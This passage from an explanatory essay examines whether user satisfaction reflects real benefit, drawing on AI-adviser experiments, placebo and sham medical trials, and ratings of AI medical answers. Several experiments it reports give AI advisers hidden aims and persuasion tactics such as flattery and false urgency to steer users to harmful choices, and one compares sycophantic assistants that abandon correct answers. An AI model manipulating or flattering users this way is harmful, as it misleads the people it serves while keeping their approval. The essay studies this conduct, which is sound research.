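Satisfaction scores may track performance better when people give them after seeing a result. The physics students reported their learning before they took the test. In the pension experiment, people saw their errors during the test and answered the survey afterwards, and those with smaller errors were more satisfied with their practice (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39). However, they still could not tell how much the explanations had contributed. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated their understanding of an AI system lower after a test of it.

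Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving students a test early in a course, so that they can compare what they feel they have learned with what they can do. The researchers also interviewed 17 students and showed each of them the results of the physics experiment at the end of the interview. Fourteen said that seeing them would change how they studied.

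## Experiments with advisers set up to mislead

In the physics and programming experiments, the researchers did not know beforehand which method would turn out worse. A more direct test of satisfaction ratings is to make a service worse on purpose and see whether they fall. The researcher writes a task with a known best answer, so nobody has to wait years for an outcome. The researcher then randomly assigns people to an honest adviser or to one instructed to promote a worse answer, without telling them which they have.

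In the simple model, S = B + A, the researcher lowers the benefit and measures how the score changes. A large fall would show that people can detect that kind of harm. If the score barely moves, people may not have seen the harm, or the misleading adviser may have had enough extra appeal to offset it. AI advisers suit this design because a researcher can change a few lines of instructions and leave everything else the same.

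### How far the ratings fall

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran such an experiment with 233 people. Each person considered three imaginary situations, for a total of 699 decisions. Some people chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. In each situation, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription. People rated the options out of 10, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

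All three advisers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The neutral adviser was told to serve the user. The second had a hidden aim. It was told it would earn 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of persuasion tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

The table gives the results, with Cohen's h in brackets. This is a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, here those for each misleading adviser and the neutral one. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

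| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% (0.68) | 59.6% (0.64) |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% (0.73) | 4.4% (0.77) |
| Called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% (0.42) | 78.9% (0.64) |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% (0.74) | 28.9% (1.14) |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
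| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% (0.68) | 41.5% (0.67) |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% (0.42) | 13.0% (0.38) |
| Called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% (0.02) | 75.6% (0.30) |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% (0.26) | 9.8% (0.31) |

The misleading advisers roughly doubled harmful switches in the purchases and more than tripled them in the emotional problems. (The abstract of this 2025 version gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser in the purchases, but its detailed results give 28.3%.) After the conversation, people who had used a misleading adviser rated the best option 0.54 to 0.84 standard deviations lower than the neutral group, and the promoted option 0.34 to 0.68 higher. The journal PNAS published a revised version in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) says the revised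 version reports that the misleading advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight.

Between 76% and 87% of people still called a misleading adviser helpful. Sabour and colleagues got these percentages by sorting people's written comments into helpful and not helpful, rather than asking a yes-or-no question, so the figures depend partly on how the researchers read the comments.

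The ratings were somewhat related to whether the adviser was misleading. Across both kinds of situation, 73 of 79 people (92%) called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 126 of 154 (82%) for the misleading ones, a gap of 11 percentage points (interval 2 to 19). The gap is too small to help much in judging a single conversation. If half of all advisers were misleading, an adviser rated helpful would still have a 47% chance of being misleading, and one not rated helpful would have a 71% chance.

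Averages over many people are more useful. With about 150 ratings of each adviser, an organisation would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap between them. But it would need an honest adviser for comparison. A company with only the misleading one would see 82% approval and probably consider that a good score.

Approval also depended on how the adviser misled people. In the emotional problems, the adviser with only a hidden aim tripled harmful switches but got almost the same approval as the neutral one. Approval fell by a statistically significant amount only in the purchases, for the adviser with persuasion tactics. The tactics did not make that adviser more harmful, but more people mentioned an ulterior motive. The lower approval may therefore reflect obvious salesmanship more than the harm itself, although each group had only about 40 people and some of these differences could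 be due to chance.

People also scored the advisers out of 10 for how sound, informative and personal the advice was, and none of these scores differed significantly between the groups. On the emotional problems, the adviser with only a hidden aim scored slightly higher for soundness than the neutral one (7.76 against 7.18). But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a full point.

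### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a much larger sample, small real payments and a standard of harm that does not depend on anyone's judgement. Of their 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors, and the rest played banks or human advisers. Each investor decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

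final value = (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both funds, so luck cannot change which one is better. For someone who invests 100 units, the fund with the low purchase fee leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units before growth, and the other leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. For someone who invests 40 units, the fund with the low purchase fee leaves more, 34.6 units compared with 33.0. The two funds leave the same amount when the investment is about 67 units.

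Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund for their amount. When a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted the better fund, 87% chose it. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 34% chose the better one, 29 percentage points fewer than without advice (interval 22 to 36). Even among those who invested 67 units or more, the misleading chatbot reduced the share choosing correctly from 88% without advice to 48%.

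Greubel and colleagues told some investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose. This made no detectable difference, and 35% of these investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one. They did not learn which fund would earn the bonus, so a more specific warning might have worked better. Human advisers without professional experience, who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund, did less damage, and 49% of their clients chose the better one.

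Investors also rated their satisfaction with the advice on a five-point scale. They gave the chatbot an average of 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a statistically significant gap. With the bank's name attached, the averages were 3.98 and 3.76. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit, in addition to comparing the products directly. That seems reasonable for a bank with several chatbots to compare, but a score of 3.75 would not look alarming by itself.

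### Who notices bad advice

The average rating may also have fallen without anyone who took the bad advice noticing a problem. Only 66% of investors followed the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 87% when it promoted the better one, and people who reject advice probably rate it lower than people who follow it. If, hypothetically, followers gave 4.28 on average and rejecters gave 2.75, whichever fund the chatbot promoted, the overall averages would be about 4.08 and 3.75, as in the experiment. The misleading chatbot would then have scored lower only because more people rejected its advice, and people who followed its bad advice would have been as satisfied as people who followed the good advice. Separate ratings from followers and rejecters would show whether this explanation is right.

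People who accept a wrong answer can also become surer of themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers didn't instruct the model to mislead, but they chose details that online text seldom mentions, so its answers were nearly always made up.

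When people were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2%. People with AI rarely said they did not know. In the first experiment, they declined 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. Guessing more often cannot by itself reduce the number of correct answers, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

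Only one of the five experiments measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it. When people with AI gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI a little less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, but their confidence was still about 74. People without AI who faced the same payments got 33% right, and their confidence was about 38.

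Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, and it is hard to infer from confidence, because Imai and colleagues found that the two can move in opposite directions. Still, an organisation that asked users how sure they were of their answers would have chosen the version that gave them false answers. The accuracy figures do not describe AI assistants in general. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often got five of the six questions right, though all of them failed the hardest one.

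### An objective assistant that people liked less

Ratings can also fall when researchers try to make an assistant better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote three sets of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly flattering version had to be supportive and disagree gently, and the strongly flattering version had to agree even when the user was wrong. A fourth version had no special instructions.

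The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one version of the adviser. On five-point scales, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the plain one, while trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. After adjustment for other differences, the plain version scored 0.64 points higher for satisfaction (interval 0.39 to 0.90) and 0.52 higher for trust (0.25 to 0.78). The flattering versions did not score significantly better than the plain one, perhaps because the plain one was already quite agreeable.

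The researchers measured accuracy separately by giving each version a standard set of factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version was right on 82% of the questions, the plain version on 60%, the mildly flattering one on 45% and the strongly flattering one on 9%. Without this pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

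The participants never rated the answers whose accuracy the researchers had measured. Their policy questions had no agreed right answer, so a tendency to give up correct answers had little chance to harm them or be noticed. The experiment shows that a company choosing by satisfaction scores would have rejected the version that best resisted pressure, and would have seen no clear difference between the plain version and one that gave in almost every time. It does not show that people prefer wrong answers.

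The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone. That version left people less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the plain version. This could be a benefit if they had been too sure, but the study cannot show whether they were.

In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and an AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points with every version of the feedback, and final quality did not detectably differ between versions. Short, simple emails may leave too little room for better feedback to matter. In experiments by Cheng (2026), people who discussed real personal conflicts with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it.

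### From planted harm to ordinary use

These experiments show that people can be satisfied with advice that makes them worse off, but not how often this happens in everyday use. The misleading advisers pursued a bad aim in every conversation, whereas an ordinary assistant may mislead people only occasionally. If one conversation in 20 were like those in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the gap in approval would shrink from about 11 points to half a point. An organisation would then need about 40,000 ratings of each version, instead of about 150, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A large AI company could collect that many, but a hospital or a small bank could not.

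Low stakes may make people less careful than they would be with their own money or health. In the index-fund experiment, an investor who put in the full 100 units could expect to lose only about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment chose products for an imaginary customer and could not read reviews or ask a friend. Real buyers can do both, so they may catch some of the bad advice that people accepted in the laboratory. But they may also trust an assistant they have used for months more than one they have just started using.

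Using an adviser for longer does not necessarily teach people whether it is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which kind of adviser they had, and the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not see the correct answers, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

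Five short conversations differ from months of use, but the result suggests that the quality of feedback matters more than the number of conversations. Outside the laboratory, that quality varies widely. Someone who orders a fitness tracker that does not exist will find out when it fails to arrive, and would probably rate the chat much lower a month later than straight after it. Someone who follows inaccurate medical advice and recovers anyway may never find out, and an investor in an expensive fund sees only that fund's returns, not what a cheaper one would have earned.

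## Sham and blinded comparisons

A patient can remember the pain before an operation, and an app user can remember feeling worse a month ago. Clinics and app makers use the same comparison when they survey people before and after a treatment and report the gain. That gain can have five parts:

gain = real effect + natural recovery + expectation + attention + wish to please

The real effect is what the drug, operation or software does by itself. Natural recovery is the improvement that would have happened anyway. Some of it is regression to the mean, which arises because people seek help when they feel unusually bad. Suppose a group of people have pain that averages 50 out of 100 and varies from day to day along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If a clinic enrols them only on days when their pain is above 60, their average score at enrolment will be about 65. On an ordinary day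 later, their average will be 50, an improvement of about 15 points without any treatment.

Expectation and attention can change how people feel. Someone who believes they are getting help may worry less about a symptom, and a nurse's time may be comforting whatever the nurse does. The wish to please changes only what people report, not how they feel.

Subtracting the control group's gain from the treated group's removes any part of the gain that both groups share. The table shows what is left.

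| Control group | What its members get | What is left in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Only the surveys | Real effect, expectation, attention, wish to please |
| Waiting list | The surveys now, the treatment later | The same, and perhaps disappointment at having to wait |
| Active | A similar experience without the supposed active ingredient | Real effect, and any difference in what the two groups expect |
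| Sham | An imitation that they cannot tell from the real treatment | Real effect |

The last row holds only if the blinding works, so careful researchers ask people to guess which treatment they had.

### Asthma: a drug, two shams and no treatment

*Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) compared sham treatments with both a real drug and no treatment in the same patients. The trial recruited 46 people with asthma who had responded to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, and 39 finished. Over four visits, each patient received an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment, one per visit in random order, and then repeated the four visits twice.

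For two hours at each visit, the researchers measured how much air each patient could blow out in one second. Patients also scored their improvement from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted these scores to percentages.

| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
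| Thought the treatment was genuine | 73% | 66% | 85% | |

These figures allow a rough split of the gain. Lung function rose by 7.1% without treatment, the placebo inhaler added 0.4 points, and the drug added another 12.6. For reported improvement, the corresponding figures are 21, 24 and 5, and the last could be due to chance. The drug therefore produced more than half of the measured gain but at most a small part of the reported one. A clinic that compared the inhalers by asking patients how much better they felt could not have distinguished the drug from the placebo.

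Wechsler and colleagues doubted that patients were being polite, because they reported some improvement even after no treatment. But a polite patient has more reason to praise an inhaler than to praise two hours of sitting in a hospital, so politeness could still explain some of the 24 points. The researchers also devised the improvement scale themselves and did not ask about symptoms before each treatment. Some patients may not have been breathless at rest, so they would have had little improvement to notice. The study was a small pilot and covered only the first two hours after treatment.

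In a trial of 610 people with asthma, some patients heard a more optimistic description of their treatment. This increased reported improvement among patients on a placebo but made no difference among those on the real drug. The result suggests that the effects of expectation and of a drug do not always add up. If both relieve the same symptom, a patient who already has relief from one may gain less from the other. Subtracting the sham group's gain can then understate what the drug would do for someone who expected no benefit.

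### Knee surgery

An operation involves far more ceremony than an inhaler. Around 2000, American surgeons performed more than 650,000 keyhole knee operations a year, often for arthritis, at roughly $5,000 each. In studies without a control group, about half the patients reported less pain. Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002), in *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, randomly assigned 180 patients to have the joint flushed out, to have it flushed and the damaged tissue trimmed, or to have a sham operation.

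For the sham, the surgeon made three small cuts in the skin, asked for the instruments, moved the knee and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of flushing the joint. Patients stayed overnight, and the nurses did not know which operation each had received. Two weeks later, 13.8% of the sham group and 13.2% of the patients who had real surgery guessed that their operation was a sham, so the blinding had worked.

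Knee pain, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about the same in all three groups.

| Average knee pain | Sham | Flushing | Flushing and trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 48.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| After two years | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |

Moseley and colleagues calculated that patients would notice a difference of about 13.5 points, which is far larger than any difference in the table. After one year, the patients who had trimming took 52.5 seconds on a test of walking and climbing stairs, compared with 45.6 seconds for the sham group. The operation may have made them slower, but the researchers tested many outcomes, so one or two differences of this size could have arisen by chance.

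A survey before and after surgery would have made the operation look effective. On a separate scale of arthritis pain, patients who had trimming went from 59.3 to 54.0 two years later. The sham group improved slightly more, from 59.5 to 52.5. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of the sham group's seven-point improvement came from the experience of surgery and how much from the usual ups and downs of arthritis.

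The patients may also have been unusually hopeful. They knew they had a one-in-three chance of a sham, and 44% of eligible patients declined to take part. Almost all the participants were men, and a single surgeon did every operation.

### Heart stents with and without drugs

A sham trial can also confirm that a treatment works, as later trials of heart stents did. A stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Stable angina is chest pain during exertion, when narrowed arteries supply too little blood to the heart muscle. In most unblinded trials, patients who received stents reported less angina or a better quality of life.

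ORBITA, published in 2017, was the first blinded trial to compare stents with a sham procedure. *The Placebo-Controlled Effect of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention on Exercise Induced Changes* reports that 105 patients received a stent and 95 a sham, after six weeks in which doctors adjusted everyone's angina drugs. Six weeks after the procedure, treadmill time had increased by 16.6 seconds more in the stent group, with an interval from −8.9 to 42.0. According to *A Narrative Review of Revascularization in Chronic Coronary Syndrome/Disease*, the stents did not reduce angina more than the sham either, although they did more to restore the heart's blood supply. The asthma drug had likewise improved a physical measure without a detectable change in how patients felt.

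Critics objected to the conclusion that stents do not relieve angina. The American College of Cardiology's *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2017) argued that the trial was too small and that a larger one might have found a modest gain. *Long-acting nitrate use before and after revascularization to evaluate angina* describes another objection, that the patients were taking about three angina drugs each. Few patients take that many in ordinary practice, and the drugs may have left little angina for a stent to relieve.

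Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) tested the second objection in the ORBITA-2 trial, reported in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*. Patients stopped taking their angina drugs and recorded their symptoms every day on a phone. After two weeks, the 301 patients who still had angina and a measurably poor blood supply to the heart went on to the procedure. A computer assigned them to a stent or a sham only after they were wearing headphones playing music and were sedated enough to stop responding to voice or touch.

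After 12 weeks, patients with stents had about 0.3 episodes of angina a day, compared with 0.7 in the sham group. About 40% of the stent group were free of angina, compared with 15% of the sham group. The stent group also scored 11.2 points higher on a 100-point quality-of-life scale (interval 6.2 to 16.1) and lasted 59.5 seconds longer on the treadmill (interval 16.0 to 103.0). The patients' reports agreed with their treadmill times.

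The blinding was good at first, when patients guessed their treatment no better than chance. By 12 weeks they guessed somewhat better, with an index of about 0.2 in both groups, where 0 means chance and 1 means everyone is right. Some may have guessed correctly because the stent had relieved their angina. But guessing "stent" may also lead a patient to report fewer symptoms. Scans of the heart under stress, which do not depend on patients' opinions, favoured the stents too.

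The confidence intervals for treadmill time in the two trials overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference between them. Rajkumar and colleagues think that the drugs explain most of it, because one trial tested what a stent adds to intensive drug treatment and the other tested what it does alone. They also compare their 59.5-second gain with the 96 seconds that an older unblinded trial found for an earlier procedure. The patients and techniques differed, but the gap would be consistent with a real effect that expectation had made look larger in the older trial. About 59% of the patients with stents in ORBITA-2 still had some angina, so although the treatment helped, it did not cure most of them.

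### Tapes with the wrong labels

Stents and knee operations differ from their shams in what happens inside the body, but researchers can also give two groups the same product and change only what they say it is for. In the late 1980s, companies sold audiotapes of music that they said contained inaudible messages to improve the listener's memory or self-esteem. *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) describes an experiment in which Pratkanis and two colleagues gave such tapes to volunteers who were interested in using them. Half the tapes were mislabelled, so some people who thought they had a self-esteem tape were listening to a memory tape, and vice versa.

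The volunteers took tests of memory and self-esteem, listened every day for five weeks and took the tests again. The tapes had no effect on either. But people whose tapes were labelled for self-esteem tended to believe that their self-esteem had improved, and people whose tapes were labelled for memory tended to believe that their memory had improved, whichever tape they had heard.

The team then repeated the experiment twice with different tapes. *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) covers all three experiments, which involved 237 people. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced the effect its makers claimed. Memory and self-esteem scores had risen in all the groups, and more than a third of participants thought they had improved specifically in the area named on the label. The researchers called the general rise a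 placebo effect, but there was no untreated group, so it could also have come from taking the same kind of test twice.

The label affected people's answers when the researchers asked whether the tape had worked, but not their answers on the self-esteem tests, which were also self-reported. To say whether the tape worked, people have to estimate a change and its cause, and the label supplied both. A label probably has less effect on a questionnaire about how someone feels today, completed at the start and again at the end, than on a single question at the end about how much the product helped.

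A different experiment, *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem*, shows how the choice of control group can change a trial's result. Some people heard tapes with hidden messages, others heard only music but believed it contained messages, and another group waited without a tape. Self-esteem rose about equally in all the groups with tapes and did not rise in the waiting group. A company that compared its tapes only with a waiting list would have got a positive result.

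### Personal advice from a chatbot

A sham chatbot is hard to build because a convincing one would still give participants a real conversation. An active control is easier. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model.

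Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than those who had not. A company with only these figures would conclude that its advice was popular and that it worked.

But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice. The chatbot made suggestions in those conversations too, such as how to pursue an interest. Followers in that group rated the advice 0.98 points higher than non-followers did, almost the same as the 1.00-point difference in the other group. So followers' higher ratings do not depend on the advice being about a personal problem. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better afterwards. Some people may also give the answers they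 think the researchers want.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and similar matters into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower), perhaps because problems are less pleasant to think about than hobbies. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed symptoms of anxiety or depression above the usual threshold, and the groups did not differ.

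Personalising the advice did seem to help a little. The researchers gave some versions of the chatbot the person's background and answers to earlier questions. People who used these versions followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked it, but they still did no better than the hobby group.

The participants reported all these outcomes themselves, including whether they had followed the advice. The wellbeing score does not show whether the advice led to a better job or a mended friendship, which might take longer than three weeks. The trial also tested only one short conversation with a model from 2024, and most people brought fairly minor problems. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either kind of chat compares with no chat. Luettgau and colleagues report,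 however, that wellbeing in both groups was roughly back at its starting level by the follow-up, so any lasting benefit was probably small.

### Wellbeing apps and waiting lists

Trials of wellbeing apps often look more encouraging. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and an AI chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. The other half were in effect a waiting-list control group, with access delayed by six months.

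Over those six months, mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations more in the group with the app. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical woman with the app was doing better than about 61% of the women on the waiting list. Women with the app also slept better, missed less work and were more likely to be seeing a therapist. Angelucci and colleagues point out that the gain is about as large as the 0.35 that other research has found for antidepressants. But the comparison with a waiting list leaves in the effect of the women's expectations, most of which drug trials usually remove by comparing the drug with a dummy pill.

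The women had responded to advertisements about emotional wellbeing and wanted digital support, so those who got the app had reason to expect it to help. The others knew they were still waiting. The outcomes were mainly the women's own answers to surveys. Some of the 0.29 may therefore come from hope, attention or gratitude, and the trial cannot show how much.

The way the women used the app fits more than one explanation of its benefit. In the first week, 82% of them used it, but fewer than 10% were using it at six months, and the average woman spent about four hours on it in total. Extending access from three months to six increased use by 39% without any further gain. Angelucci and colleagues think that the women learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app, and the women did report doing more of what it recommends, such as breathing exercises and regular sleep routines. But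 a benefit that came from hope or from having been chosen would not grow with use either. The gain did last six months, whereas expectation might well have faded by then.

The results do not contradict those of Luettgau and colleagues, since months of access to exercises and a chatbot is a much larger intervention than one conversation. But the two trials would be easier to compare if the Mexican control group had received a similar-looking app with a chatbot for talking about hobbies. The treatment and control groups would then both have had a new app on their phones and a reason to expect it to help.

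### Believing that an AI is helping

An active control does not remove the effect of expectation if people expect more from one product than the other, and the word "AI" may be enough to raise expectations. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this much as the study with mislabelled tapes did. They gave people word puzzles and told them that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them. No AI was involved, and the puzzles were equally hard throughout. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, those who believed they had help expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had.

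People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles. This could mean that confidence helps, or just that people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

Warning people that the AI was bad did not remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues asked people to tell letters apart quickly, and told some of them that an AI would make them worse at it. Again there was no AI. People expected to do well with the AI however it was described, and performed slightly better when they thought it was present.

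These were short, simple tasks, but the same expectation could affect ratings of working tools. METR's programmers believed that AI had saved them almost as much time as they had forecast, although it had slowed them down. If a company adds an AI label to an existing feature, the feature's ratings may rise for the same reason. The company could check by showing the label to a random half of its users without changing the feature.

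### Whether relief from a sham counts as benefit

If a treatment is meant to relieve a symptom, and people say a sham relieved it, it may seem odd to deny that the sham helped them. Under the FDA glossary, benefit includes how a person feels, and the asthma patients reported about twice as much improvement after a sham as after no treatment. Wechsler and colleagues write that placebo effects "can be clinically meaningful". They distinguish the disease (what is wrong in the body) from the illness (what the patient experiences). According to *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a summary by the agency that funded the trial, treatment should improve both.

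Asthma also provides the best argument on the other side, because patients can feel better while their airways remain dangerously blocked. Science-Based Medicine's *asthma placebo and how not to kill your patients*, written by a physician, stresses that the inflammation can do long-term damage and that breathing is easy and inexpensive to measure. Someone who feels better after sham acupuncture may put off using an inhaler that would open the airways. Wechsler and colleagues likewise recommend relying more on objective measures when treating asthma, though they add that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients than a breathing test.

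Arthritis of the knee is different because patients mainly want less pain, and less pain is a benefit even if it comes from the ritual of surgery. But relief that a sham provides equally well is a poor reason to choose an operation. At $5,000 each, 650,000 operations a year cost $3.25 billion, and each one carries some risk. If the relief comes from attention and hope, something cheaper and safer might provide it, such as a course of exercise with a kind physiotherapist. A patient who would otherwise do nothing may still be better off with the operation, though the knee trial could not test that. A health service that could pay for something else probably is not better off funding it.

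The relief may also depend on a false belief. Moseley's patients had written in their own records that they might receive only placebo surgery. Patients in an ordinary clinic have not agreed to this, so a doctor who knowingly sold them a sham would be deceiving them to comfort them.

A chatbot that comforts people may also give them advice that they act on. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 62% of people who said their problem was very serious also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The risk was low in that trial, because reviewers judged that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages might contain harmful advice, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone. But a chat about hobbies left people feeling just as well, without giving them advice to act on about their health or marriage.

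## Lay and expert ratings of AI medical and legal answers

Luettgau and colleagues could compare only how people felt after a chat, because a question about a career or a friendship seldom has one right answer. Medical and legal questions more often do. Researchers can ask lay readers to rate an AI answer, ask doctors or lawyers to judge it, and record what happens when lay people use it to make a decision, but the results do not always match.

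### What lay readers think of medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, along with the doctors' replies. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low accuracy, meaning that most of the verdicts were "maybe" or "no".

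In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions with one answer to each. The researchers drew the answers at random from 30 replies by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and did not tell participants who had written them. Scores run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
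| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' replies on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Readers rated the high-accuracy answers above the low-accuracy ones, but the gap was too small to help someone judge a single answer. An AI answer from this set has a 44% chance of being low accuracy, and a reader calling it valid lowers that chance only to 42%.

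The label "low accuracy" may be too harsh. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" was given that label, and the physicians knew they were grading an AI. Three of them later graded the doctors' replies, again knowing the source, and scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians graded both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The two panels may have had different standards, but some of the answers that lay readers liked were probably more accurate than they were labelled.

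The doctors' replies were also a fairly weak standard of comparison. One of them opened with "2 difficulties with: this question." The doctors' replies averaged 47 words and the AI answers 40 to 44, so readers were not simply favouring longer answers. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

### When clinicians prefer the chatbot

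In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to patients' questions on a public social media forum, and their expert raters scored the chatbot's answers higher for both quality and empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher on both, and liked and trusted them more. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) mentions other studies in which physicians and consumers both strongly preferred chatbot text.

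When lay and expert raters both prefer the chatbot's answers, the answers may be better, or their fluency and warmth may have swayed both groups, which is the problem of shared error from the simple model. The repeat study offers some evidence for each explanation. Its researchers coded the replies' content and found that the chatbot's replies had more validation of the patient's feelings, more praise for seeking help and fewer signs of hurry. The chatbot's replies also contained more biomedical information, which is an advantage if the information is correct.

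In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, raters used ten qualities to judge answers to questions from the forum site Reddit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings on nine of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on seven. Replies from users tagged as physicians received at least 45% unfavourable ratings on nine of the ten. Doctors probably write less carefully for strangers on a forum than for their own patients, so these results do not show that a chatbot is better than a doctor in a clinic.

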